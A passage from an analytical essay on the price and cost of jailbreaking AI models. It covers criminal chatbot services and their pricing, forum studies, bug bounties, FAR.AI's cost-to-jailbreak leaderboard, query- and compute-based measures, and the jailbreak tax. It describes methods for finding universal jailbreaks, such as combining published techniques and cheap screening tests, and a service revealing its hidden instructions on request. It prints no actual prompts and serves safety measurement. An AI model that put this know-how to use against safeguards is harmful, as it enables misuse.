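ThreatDown could identify Kriminal's models because the code that its website sends to every visitor names its suppliers. Kriminal charges 10 cents for a message answered by Grok and 15 cents for one answered by Anthropic's Claude. The seller and the date are the same for both, so the extra 5 cents might seem to show that Claude is harder to jailbreak. But Kriminal offers Claude for long documents, which cost more to process. To find the price of the jailbreak, an observer would have to subtract the cost of ordinary access:

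price of the jailbreak = price of an unrestricted message − price of an ordinary message

If an ordinary message cost 2 cents with Grok and 7 cents with Claude (invented figures), the jailbreak would account for 8 cents of the price in both cases. Those 8 cents would still include the seller's profit and any compensation for risk.

For some services the remainder looks very small. The cheapest plans from MessiahGPT and Kriminal cost less than the $20 a month that OpenAI charges for ChatGPT Plus, although Kriminal's covers only about 200 messages. Kriminal claims on its home page to have more than 18,400 messages sent and 2,300 active users, or about eight messages per user. If those are lifetime totals and users paid the listed rates for every message, the service has taken in between $1,840 and $2,760.

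A lifetime subscription to WormGPT 4 costs less than four and a half months at the monthly rate, and the seller also offers the source code. A seller with a lasting advantage over rivals would have little reason to sell so cheaply.

### What the first services charged

The earliest systematic price data are from 2023. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched nine underground marketplaces and forums and found 14 malicious chatbot services, at prices from 78 cents for 50 messages to $199 a month. They thought prices reflected the method, with services based on jailbreak prompts often cheaper than those based on specially trained models. Their table makes this doubtful, because XXXGPT relied on a jailbreak prompt and cost $90 a month, while Evil-GPT and WolfGPT, which the table places in the same technical category, cost $10 and $150.

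FreedomGPT charged $10 for 100 messages, or 10 cents each, the same as Kriminal now charges for Grok. FreedomGPT said it used an open model whose safeguards someone had already removed, whereas Kriminal has to get past a company's safeguards. The matching prices give no sign that buyers pay more when there is a safeguard to beat, but they are about three years apart, so safeguards may still add to the price.

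The researchers paid for ten services and received access to seven. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took the money and delivered nothing. Three in ten matches one expert's guess at the share of stolen-card sellers who cheat, though ten purchases are too few to establish a rate. Another seller became suspicious when the researchers asked how well his product worked, and refused to deal with them.

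Lin and colleagues also traced payments to WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses and counted $28,325 in less than two months of 2023. Records of completed payments are much rarer in this research than asking prices. Other customers complained of paying WormGPT for nothing, however, so the payments don't show what the buyers received. The researchers say the amounts matched the selling prices, but the 57 payments in Ethereum averaged $27, about a quarter of the listed monthly fee of €109, and the 27 in Bitcoin averaged $992. Some of the larger payments may have been for longer or private access. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, which covers research by the security company Cato Networks, gives prices under the WormGPT name of about €550 for a year and €5,000 for a private installation.

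By March 2024, only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained still worked. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the old models they used, and two because their websites closed. In all five cases, a buyer who had paid for a year would have lost most of that year's service, even though no company had fixed a jailbreak.

### Interest without much use

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for signs that criminals use these products. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and found 97,895 threads begun between November 2022 and December 2025. Two of the researchers analyzed about 3,200 threads closely. They later extended the data to July 10, 2026, and read another 575 threads.

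New chatbots for criminals drew waves of excitement, especially in 2023, but most of the discussion was requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking. The researchers found very little about how anyone used the tools and no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with them. Many reviewers said the chatbots were not particularly useful. Experienced programmers could get help with ordinary code from mainstream chatbots without a jailbreak.

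In 2024, people claiming to have developed one much-publicized chatbot wrote that it was only an unrestricted version of ChatGPT, and that anyone could get the same results or better with a well-known jailbreak or with the free model they had used. They were complaining about press coverage, so they had a reason to play down their product, but they also had a reason to defend its value to customers.

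From late 2024, forum members complained that new jailbreaks for the leading models had become scarce and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many turned to open models that run on their own computers. A jailbreak for a downloaded model keeps working because no company can change the model, but these models were slower and generally much worse. In 2026 members were still looking for jailbreaks, and the methods had become more elaborate. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough friction to hold back large-scale misuse by beginners, even though determined users can get around them.

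The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it misses closed groups. Its automatic sorting into topics also left 43.7% of the threads in one site's AI sections unclassified, so the counts of threads by topic are too low. Hughes and colleagues argue that a method that worked well would probably have produced tutorials and paid services on the open forums, as earlier methods did. That is persuasive for fake accounts or malware but less so for jailbreaks, because anyone who advertises a working jailbreak helps the AI company find and block it.

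They also suggest using a price to measure safeguards. In 2023 a seller on one forum offered to make fake nude images of real women for $1 each, or 90 for $75. If mainstream image generators refuse such requests, abusers have to pay a specialist, and the specialist's price could indicate how well the refusals work. The idea is plausible in one direction, since a popular generator that made such images for free would leave the specialist with few customers. But better open image models would also lower the specialist's price, even if every company's safeguards were improving, because the price would reflect the cheapest way to get the image from any model.

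### Why there is so little to buy

A jailbreak costs almost nothing to copy. Suppose someone spends $1,000 finding one and hopes to sell it to 100 people at $10 each. The first buyer can post it on a forum or resell it for $5, and the finder may never make a second sale. As with the Windows exploit in Schechter's time, the price of one copy would be a poor measure of the cost of discovery.

Running the jailbreak behind a website doesn't solve this problem well, even though customers pay for answers and aren't supposed to see it. When ThreatDown asked Kriminal what instructions it ran under, the service printed them in full. Lin and colleagues recovered 52 hidden jailbreak prompts from chatbots on public websites. A rival could obtain a seller's jailbreak by sending a few messages.

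The jailbreak also loses its value quickly, in a way the seller can't control. A buyer who expects to make $20 a day from it, again an invented figure, should pay no more than $100 if it will last five days and $40 if it will last two. Each additional customer sends more suspicious requests to the same company and probably shortens the jailbreak's life, so the seller earns more by selling widely but each buyer gets less for his money.

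Quality is also hard to check. Buyers have to see a jailbreak work before they can judge it, but once they have seen the text they no longer need to pay. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described this as a general problem with selling information. A demonstration video doesn't help much; Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* calls a recording that promoted Xanthorox an advertising stunt. Even an answer from the jailbroken chatbot can mislead, because someone who needs a chatbot to write malware may not be able to tell good malware from bad.

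Free alternatives are probably the strongest limit on the price of jailbreaks. In 2023 Lin and colleagues found 198 malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where people publish chatbots, and 143 of them displayed their jailbreak prompts openly. On FlowGPT, the malicious chatbots had been used an average of 10,603 times each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary ones. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum members sharing prompts and lessons from their own attempts in 2026. Rapid7 says that buyers with little money often still default to free tools and stolen accounts.

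Sophos also reports a growing number of advertisements in 2026 for people who can make AI models useful for crime, including prompt engineers. Hiring someone probably serves a serious criminal better than buying a single jailbreak, since an employee can find another when the first one stops working. The criminal then pays a wage instead of a listed price, and Sophos gives no wage figures.

For these reasons, the price of a jailbreak is hard to interpret even when it is known. It should rise if AI companies make new jailbreaks harder to find and, as with stolen cards, fall if they block existing ones faster. It can also stay near zero while a company's safeguards improve, if buyers switch to a weaker model that is good enough for them.

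### Unpatched flaws, which do sell

Zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the manufacturer doesn't know about, have a real market. Like jailbreaks, they are information that anyone can copy and that becomes worthless once someone fixes the flaw. Brokers nevertheless publish offers of millions of dollars to researchers for them, mostly to resell to governments. These are some of the highest published offers for an attack that takes over a phone remotely.

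| Date | Broker | Phone | Highest offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone | $500,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone | $1.5 million |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone | $2 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Android | $2.5 million |
| April 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone | $5–7 million |

The required attacks differ in detail. The top offers in 2019, for example, were for attacks that work without the victim clicking on anything.

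Many people take this rise as a sign that phones have become more secure. When Crowdfense published its 2024 list, TechCrunch reported that prices were going up because companies had hardened their products. In 2019, Zerodium's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, similarly said that his company paid more for Android exploits than for iPhone ones because Android was getting harder to attack with each release. He added that researchers were offering so many iPhone exploits that Zerodium had begun to refuse some. At the same time, Zerodium cut its offer for a one-click iPhone attack from $1.5 million to $1 million. In May 2020 it stopped buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for a few months because it had received too many.

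This is better evidence than a price alone, because the buyer said what was happening to supply. But Bekrar was also negotiating, since a broker who announces that iPhone exploits are plentiful encourages researchers to accept less for theirs.

Government demand can raise offers for phone exploits even when phones have not become harder to attack. In September 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero raised its top offer from $200,000 to $20 million and said that the final customer was a country outside NATO. Encrypted messaging has probably increased demand as well, since an agency that can no longer read messages in transit has more reason to break into the phone that receives them. The published figures are maximums, and brokers rarely reveal what they actually pay.

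Exploits can sell for so much partly because their buyers have fewer substitutes than buyers of jailbreaks. An intelligence agency that wants to read a particular person's messages has to break into that person's phone, while someone who wants a phishing e-mail can get it from any capable model, including one with no safeguards. An exploit can also keep working after it is discovered, because many people are slow to update their phones, but an AI company can change a model on its own servers for every user at once.

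A jailbreak might therefore become valuable where only one or two models can do what the buyer needs. If a single leading model could find serious software flaws or give useful help with a biological weapon, a buyer could not switch to a free one. The buyer may also be a government or someone else who doesn't shop on public forums, so the price would not be listed publicly.

### Bounties

A company can also set a price by offering a reward for jailbreaks, much as Schechter proposed for software. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get GPT-5 to answer all ten of its biological safety questions with a single universal jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first team to do it using several jailbreaks. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 that year for universal jailbreaks in the same general area.

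The terms matter as much as the amounts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) surveyed them in August 2026 in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers.

| Developer | Route for reporting jailbreaks | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants only, with a nondisclosure agreement |
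| Anthropic | Bounty for the same weapons | Accepted applicants only, with a nondisclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | Cyber channel for Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone and unpaid, with no nondisclosure agreement |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | None in their vulnerability programs | – |

In the two paid programs, the company judges each submission against criteria that the finder can't see. The finder needs the company's permission to publish, even after the company has fixed the problem. In the cyber channel, the finder can tell other affected developers and can publish once Anthropic has agreed on the timing. Barton-Cooper e-mailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak in October 2025, including answers about a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

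A nondisclosure agreement lowers the real value of a reward. If publishing would bring a researcher $10,000 worth of reputation or future work, a $25,000 bounty that forbids it is worth only $15,000 to them. One commenter on the forum Hacker News was interested in the subject of OpenAI's 2026 bounty but thought the agreement was "a lot to ask". If such agreements keep skilled people away, a bounty can go unclaimed even when the model is easy to break.

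The evidence from a jailbreak bounty depends heavily on who tries and what they test. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a model protected by a prototype safeguard. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and nobody succeeded. This is weak evidence that the jailbreak would cost more than $15,000, because most participants were probably not working mainly for the money. If one person had won the full amount, the group would have earned about $5 an hour. The prototype also refused so many harmless requests that Anthropic could not have used it in a product.

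In February 2025 Anthropic tested a more practical version in public. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, not much more than before, and within a week four of them had passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total, or about $15 per participant hour. The safeguard, the rules and the people had changed between the two tests, so the outcomes can't show which change made the difference.

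A claimed bounty shows that somebody could break the safeguard and was willing to hand over the method for the reward, but not how much work that took. The winner may have needed one evening, or may have spent $40,000 worth of time hoping to win $20,000. Similarly, a report that Anthropic receives for nothing through the free cyber channel may have taken its finder weeks. A claimed bounty also applies only to the version tested, since the company presumably blocks the winning method afterwards.

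OpenAI pays only the first finder, while Schechter's design pays for each distinct flaw. Under OpenAI's rule, a second person with a different jailbreak has no financial reason to report it after the first claim, so the company doesn't learn how many jailbreaks work. Rising rewards, offered all year and paid for each new method, would give a better lower bound. They would also cost more, particularly at the beginning, when the easiest jailbreaks would be reported together.

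Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that researchers without well-paid legitimate channels might sell jailbreaks on the black market. On the public forums, such a seller would find it hard to earn as much as a bounty pays. WormGPT's total recorded revenue over nearly two months was $28,325, slightly more than one $25,000 reward, and earning it required advertising and running a service. Kriminal's claimed traffic would be worth at most about a tenth of that reward. A $25,000 bounty is therefore probably enough to outbid the sellers of criminal chatbots, but a government that pays millions of dollars for a phone exploit could easily offer more for a jailbreak it needed.

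## Estimating the cost of a jailbreak without a market

Jailbreaks are rarely sold openly, but testers can search for one themselves and record what they spend. The nonprofit FAR.AI did this in July 2026 with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. It estimated what an attacker would pay to find one working jailbreak, which is called the cost to jailbreak here. This estimate is the closest thing so far to a price for getting past an AI company's safeguards.

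### 1,500 attacks on four models

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and public forums, and wrote software to combine them. More than 100 million combinations were possible. The software picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, put together another 500. Each of the 1,500 variants was a fixed recipe that the team could use with any harmful request.

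The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of a domain's requests.

Trying every variant on every request and every model would have taken 2.16 million queries. The team instead tried each variant on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than half. Variants that passed then had to work on at least half of 24 new requests before the team ran them on all 72.

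Three automated graders checked whether a response complied with the request, addressed the attacker's actual goal and contained enough harmful detail. Gleave explained in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the project, that newer models often answer dangerous questions without refusing but include only safe information, so checking only for refusals counts too many successful jailbreaks.

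| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random variants | From 500 expert variants | Average cost, random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

In cyberattacks, Grok's weakest domain by this measure, the average was $24. The count behind the $58 figure includes any variant that was universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is therefore wrong to describe $58 as enough for an attack that works in every domain.

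Gemini also held up in biology. Gleave said that developers started with biological safeguards, and that safeguards take about a year of work. Grading errors may also have lowered the biology scores. When people checked 600 responses by hand, they found that the graders had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. If the graders missed a third of every variant's successes, a biological jailbreak that worked every time would have scored only 67%. Grading errors are probably not the main explanation, because the graders also missed 27% of the jailbreaks about explosives, yet some variants still scored over 75% there. The graders probably missed mostly vaguer answers.

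### From spending to a price

The figures of $58 and $278 are simple averages:

average cost = money spent testing a model / universal jailbreaks found

Multiplying the average cost per jailbreak by the number of jailbreaks gives a total of about $3,650 for the random search on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. A jailbreak cost 4.8 times as much on Gemini as on Grok, partly because the search found 3.5 times as many on Grok and partly because the team spent $1,350 more on Gemini. Google may charge more per token, or Gemini may write longer answers. If Google halved Gemini's price, a jailbreak would cost half as much, although the safeguards would be the same.

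An attacker needs one jailbreak, not 63, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding just one. They imagine an attacker who works through the variants in random order. He tries each on eight requests and gives up on it unless at least four succeed. If it passes, he continues until he has made 103 attempts, which is enough to distinguish fairly reliably between a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. He stops at the first variant that proves universal. The estimate is:

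cost of one jailbreak = price per query × queries per variant × variants tried × correction for near-duplicates

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a query costs 5 cents, 10% of variants pass the short test and 5% of all variants are universal. Testing a variant takes an average of 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5 queries, which cost 87.5 cents. The attacker has to try about 20 variants to find a universal one, so he spends about $17.50. Without the short test he would run all 103 queries on every variant and spend about $103.

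The correction for near-duplicates then raises the estimate if the working jailbreaks resemble one another. Timm and colleagues measure the similarity of two variants by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either, leaving out any that every variant contains. Two variants that share two techniques and have one more each are 50% similar. If all the jailbreaks found count equally, the formula simplifies to:

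correction = 1 + (jailbreaks found − 1) × average similarity

In the example, 1,000 variants would include 50 universal jailbreaks. If these were 10% similar on average, the correction would be 5.9 and the estimate would rise from $17.50 to $103. If 100 of the variants were universal jailbreaks and just as similar, the estimate would be $95, less than a tenth lower.

The correction may not belong in the formula. Timm and colleagues argue that a cluster of similar jailbreaks is harder to find than the same number of different ones. But an attacker drawing at random from the same 1,000 variants would need about 20 tries whether the 50 that work are all alike or all different. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with his own collection of techniques, because if he lacks the idea behind ten similar jailbreaks, he can't use any of them. It also matters to the company, which might block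 all ten with one fix. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the press release, describes the 448 jailbreaks for Grok as "distinct", which overstates their variety if many of them share most of their techniques.

These are the estimates for finding one jailbreak.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, short test first | Grok 4.5, full test only | Gemini 3.1 Pro, short test first | Gemini 3.1 Pro, full test only |
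| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

The two methods give different answers about where Grok is weakest. Cyber is the cheapest domain by average cost, at $24, but the most expensive of these four by the estimate for one jailbreak. The jailbreaks that worked in cyber may have been unusually similar, or more of them may have barely passed 75%, since the formula gives those less weight.

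The result also depends on how sensibly the attacker spends money. Timm and colleagues label safeguards weak below $500, moderate up to $5,000 and strong above that. By this scale, Gemini's cyber safeguards are moderate against an attacker who runs the short test and strong against one who doesn't. When the length and strictness of the short test varied, the median estimate across the five domains ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini. Grok was cheaper than Gemini at every setting, so the ranking of the models is much more reliable than any dollar figure.

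### A bound from zero successes

The team found nothing to divide by for Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it estimated a minimum cost. Suppose that 0.3% of all possible variants are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random variants would all fail is then 0.997 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 5%. If the true share were any higher, a search that found nothing would be even less likely. The general rule is:

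highest plausible share = 3 / number of variants tested

After 1,000 straight failures, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 variants in 1,000 work, so an attacker would need to try at least 333 on average. Multiplying 333 by the cost of testing one variant gives the minimum average cost of finding a jailbreak. A minimum of $14,200 implies a cost of about $43 per variant.

This is a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If exactly 0.3% of variants worked, an attacker who spent $4,300 to try 100 of them would have a 26% chance of finding at least one that worked.

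The figure of $43 also seems too high for an attacker who runs the short test. The team spent an average of only $3.65 per variant on Grok and $5 on Gemini, for all five domains together. Timm and colleagues give the same minimum of $14,200 with and without the short test, although the test cuts the estimates for Grok and Gemini by a factor of 5 to 11. An attacker facing a model that nearly always refuses would drop almost every variant after eight attempts instead of 103, so his minimum by the published formula should be closer to $1,100.

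The press release's gap of "more than a hundredfold" compares the $58 average with this $14,200 minimum. Assuming the same attacker for both models gives a smaller gap. Without the short test, jailbreaking Grok costs $719 to $954, so the minimum for Claude is 15 to 20 times as high. With the test, if the $1,100 figure is right, the gap is 5 to 11 times. The true gap could be far larger, since Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol may have no universal jailbreak of this kind. The difference is clearer in the success counts than in the costs, since 385 of the expert's 500 variants worked on Grok and none worked on Claude.

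The $14,200 figure also appears for Grok and Gemini in biology. Four models have the same figure even though their makers presumably charge different prices, which suggests that it mostly reflects the size of the search. Readers can't use it to tell whether Claude is better protected than Grok against biological misuse, or by how much.

### What the expert added

On Grok, 77% of the expert's variants were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random variants. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. FAR.AI describes this as roughly ten times as many jailbreaks, but there were half as many expert variants as random ones, so the expert's success rate was 12 times as high on Grok and 26 times as high on Gemini.

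Most of the random variants that worked did so in only one domain, while many of the expert's worked in three or more. The expert had left out techniques that seldom help and concentrated on a few with a good record, without tailoring them to any model. The expert mostly found more jailbreaks in the same domains where random variants did best. Across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, the random and expert success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. A company could therefore use cheap random testing to learn which domains need attention, even if it greatly underestimates how easily a skilled person could jailbreak the model.

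FAR.AI did not publish an average cost for the expert's jailbreaks. If testing an expert variant had cost as much as testing a random one, the average would have been about $5 for Grok and $11 for Gemini. The true figures would be somewhat higher, because more of the expert's variants would have reached the longer tests and the expert's time also costs money. If that time had cost $5,000, it would have added $13 to each of the 385 Grok jailbreaks.

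An attacker who already has the expert's knowledge would probably jailbreak Grok on the first or second try. Acquiring that knowledge is the expensive part, and none of FAR.AI's figures include its cost.

### What the dollar figure leaves out

FAR.AI tested only fixed recipes, not adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's responses. Gleave said that adaptive attacks can be much more powerful, though they use more queries. The $14,200 minimum therefore does not apply to adaptive attackers, who might break Claude for less. FAR.AI chose the easier test because it wanted a standard that every company could meet. Timm and colleagues say that passing it does not make a model secure.

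The estimates also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. Its ingredients are mostly public, but someone would still have to collect and adapt them and write a program to combine and test them. If that took a programmer a month at $10,000, the first jailbreak for Grok would cost $10,058 and the next one $58. If the attacker split the cost of the program with a hundred others, each would pay about $158 for a first jailbreak. FAR.AI's announcement presents the figures as a gauge of difficulty for someone with its tools, "not a price anyone would pay on a market".

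The attacker would also lose accounts to bans during the search, but FAR.AI counted only the fees for using the models. In the invented example above, the attacker sends 350 openly harmful queries to find one jailbreak. If he loses a $10 account every 50 queries, he spends $70 on seven accounts, four times what he spends on the queries. Gleave thinks bans are weak for now because resellers sell new accounts cheaply. He suggests that companies require a minimum deposit, which would make changing accounts expensive without asking honest users for identification. If the attacker lost a $100 deposit with each ban, the seven accounts would cost him $700.

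Better automation can lower the cost of a jailbreak while the safeguard stays the same. Suppose an expert needs a week to break a model, at $100 an hour, and someone then writes a program that does it in 5,000 queries at 5 cents each. The cost falls from $4,000 to $250. CAPTCHA-solving prices fell in the same way when recruiters found cheaper workers. Testers can control for this effect by running the same attacks on an old model and a new one, as FAR.AI did with Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. Its expert's variants included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older model and none for the newer one, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 and sometimes worse. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two models that held, had also resisted every variant.

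FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as companies release new models, but no one seems to have published a cost for later models such as Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Other tests of newer models report success rates instead. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran two kinds of automated attack on three Claude models. The attacks succeeded in 2.7% of attempts on Fable 5, 5.8% on Opus 4.8 and 8.2% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. If each attempt cost the same, a success on Fable 5.1 would cost about a third as much as one on Fable 5. But these attempts targeted single requests, so they don't show that Fable 5.1 has a universal jailbreak.

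Gray Swan (2026), which tests models for AI developers, launched a public tracker in December that covers 17 kinds of test. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. FAR.AI left out this kind of attack, but Gray Swan doesn't express the result as a cost either.

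### Computation, queries and expert hours

Other researchers measure an attacker's effort without using dollars. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) borrows from cryptography, as Schechter did, and counts the arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those of the target model, any helper model and the grader. It then measures how many operations the attack needs, on average, to work on half of a set of harmful requests. This count doesn't change when computers get cheaper or a company changes its prices.

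They tested ten small open models with three kinds of attack. The results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, show how much the choice of attack matters.

| Size of model, in billions of parameters | Most expensive attack, trillions of operations | Cheapest attack, trillions of operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 20 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 174 | 13.4 |
| 7 | 400 | 22.8 |

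The largest model seems 20 times as strong as the smallest against the most expensive attack, but it is less than three times as strong against the cheapest. A sensible attacker would use the cheapest, so only the right-hand column counts under Schechter's definition of the cost to break.

More training did not always make a model harder to jailbreak. After the first stage that taught the model Tulu 3 to follow instructions, the most efficient attack needed 52 trillion operations. After the final stage, which produced the version that users get, it needed half as many, 26 trillion.

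Attackers can also save computation by preparing an attack on one model and using it on another. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this, it took little computation but succeeded on only 15% of the requests, so it never reached their 50% mark.

Even the most expensive attack took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or 1.5 to 5 cents per request at an assumed $1 an hour. This way of estimating cost is hard to apply to the models most people use, because it requires the number of parameters, which companies generally keep secret.

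*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts queries to the target model instead. Every attack on a commercial model has to send queries, and anyone can count them. The company also sees them, so each one adds to the risk of a ban. The paper compared 11 attacks at equal numbers of queries and found that their ranking changed with the number. On one model, one attack had succeeded in 60.5% of cases after five queries and another in 43.5%, but after 100 queries the first had reached 91.5% and the second 96%. A tester who stopped at five would have wrongly judged the first attack stronger, and so overestimated how well the model resists a patient attacker.

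Some attacks use a second model to prepare their queries so that they need fewer queries to the target. He and colleagues count calls to the second model separately, though these may add little to the cost. Their attack broke GPT-5 on 85% of requests within 20 queries each, using an average of about seven calls to a small helper model. If a GPT-5 query cost 5 cents and a helper call a tenth of a cent, an attacker would pay at most about $1.01 per request, including less than a cent for the helper. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) counts only queries to the target.

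Counting queries per request measures the cost of getting one answer, while FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Someone with ten questions could pay up to $1.01 for each and never need a universal jailbreak. At the lowest estimate for Grok, $102, finding one would save money only for someone with more than about a hundred questions. The two prices come from different models, so this comparison is only an illustration. Gleave thinks testers may focus too much on universal jailbreaks, since one answer to the right question could do great harm.

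All of these measures depend on what counts as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports two success rates for the same kind of attack. The rate was 96% when responses were searched for certain keywords and 2.7% when another model graded them more carefully. At 5 cents per attempt, a success costs about 5 cents by the lenient standard and $1.85 by the strict one, a 36-fold difference even though the model's safeguards are the same.

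A third way to estimate the cost is to count the hours an expert needs, which accounts for the skill and adaptation that FAR.AI's method leaves out. According to the podcast's notes on the interview, a determined expert needs weeks to break an OpenAI or Anthropic model. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours for an open model. At an assumed $100 an hour, two 40-hour weeks would cost $8,000 and four hours $400. The $8,000 can be less than the $14,200 minimum for Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol because that minimum covers only someone who tries fixed recipes at random, while an expert can adapt the attack as he goes.

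Expert hours are hard to compare, however. Experts differ in skill, they learn from one model how to attack the next, and a tester who has been paid for a month may not hurry. One expert's time also doesn't show how much times vary between experts. If three experts took 10, 40 and 200 hours, the average would be 83, but an attacker could hire the one who took 10.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a system that gives jailbreaks unitless scores. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the system, which covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and scores how easy each one is to find and to use, both from 0 to 3. It gives the most weight to another score, for how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could get elsewhere. FAR.AI's figures don't adjust for this. If Grok gives equally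 good help for $58, an attacker has no reason to spend $14,200 on a jailbreak for Claude, which would score 0 for what it adds.

### Paying for worse answers

A jailbreak can also make the answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much worse. Nobody can easily check whether a bomb recipe is good, so they used questions with known answers, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They made models refuse these questions, through instructions or further training, or by rewording the mathematics to sound dangerous. Then they used eight existing jailbreaks to get answers anyway and compared them with the original model's:

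jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the relative drop in a model's accuracy after a jailbreak. It counts only the questions the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't affect the figure. If a jailbreak cut a model's accuracy from 90% to 45%, the tax would be 50%.

The tax was as high as 92% in mathematics, which would reduce a model's accuracy from 90% to about 7%. But some jailbreaks that got past the refusals just as often barely reduced accuracy. The loss therefore depended on the jailbreak, and an attacker who knew this would choose one with a low tax.

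The tax raises the attacker's cost per correct answer. At 5 cents per query, that cost is 5.6 cents with the original model and 69 cents after a jailbreak with a 92% tax. An attacker who can't tell which answers are correct also has to test them, and for a weapon, testing could be far more expensive and dangerous than asking the question.

Gleave does not think anyone should rely on the jailbreak tax for safety. On the podcast he cited newer work by Daniel Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic, who found almost no tax in recent models. He thinks this is most likely because more capable models can still answer well when jailbroken, though the tax may simply vary between models. Anthropic would presumably have preferred to find that jailbreaks spoil its models' answers, which makes the result more believable. Gleave added that even a worse answer helps an attacker if it is better than the answer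 from a model that is easier to break.

Timm and colleagues graded responses for detail and relevance but didn't check their accuracy, so some of the jailbreaks counted in the $58 average may have produced convincing but wrong answers. They also had no unrestricted version of most of the models to compare with. Gleave wants the developers, who have such versions, to make this comparison.
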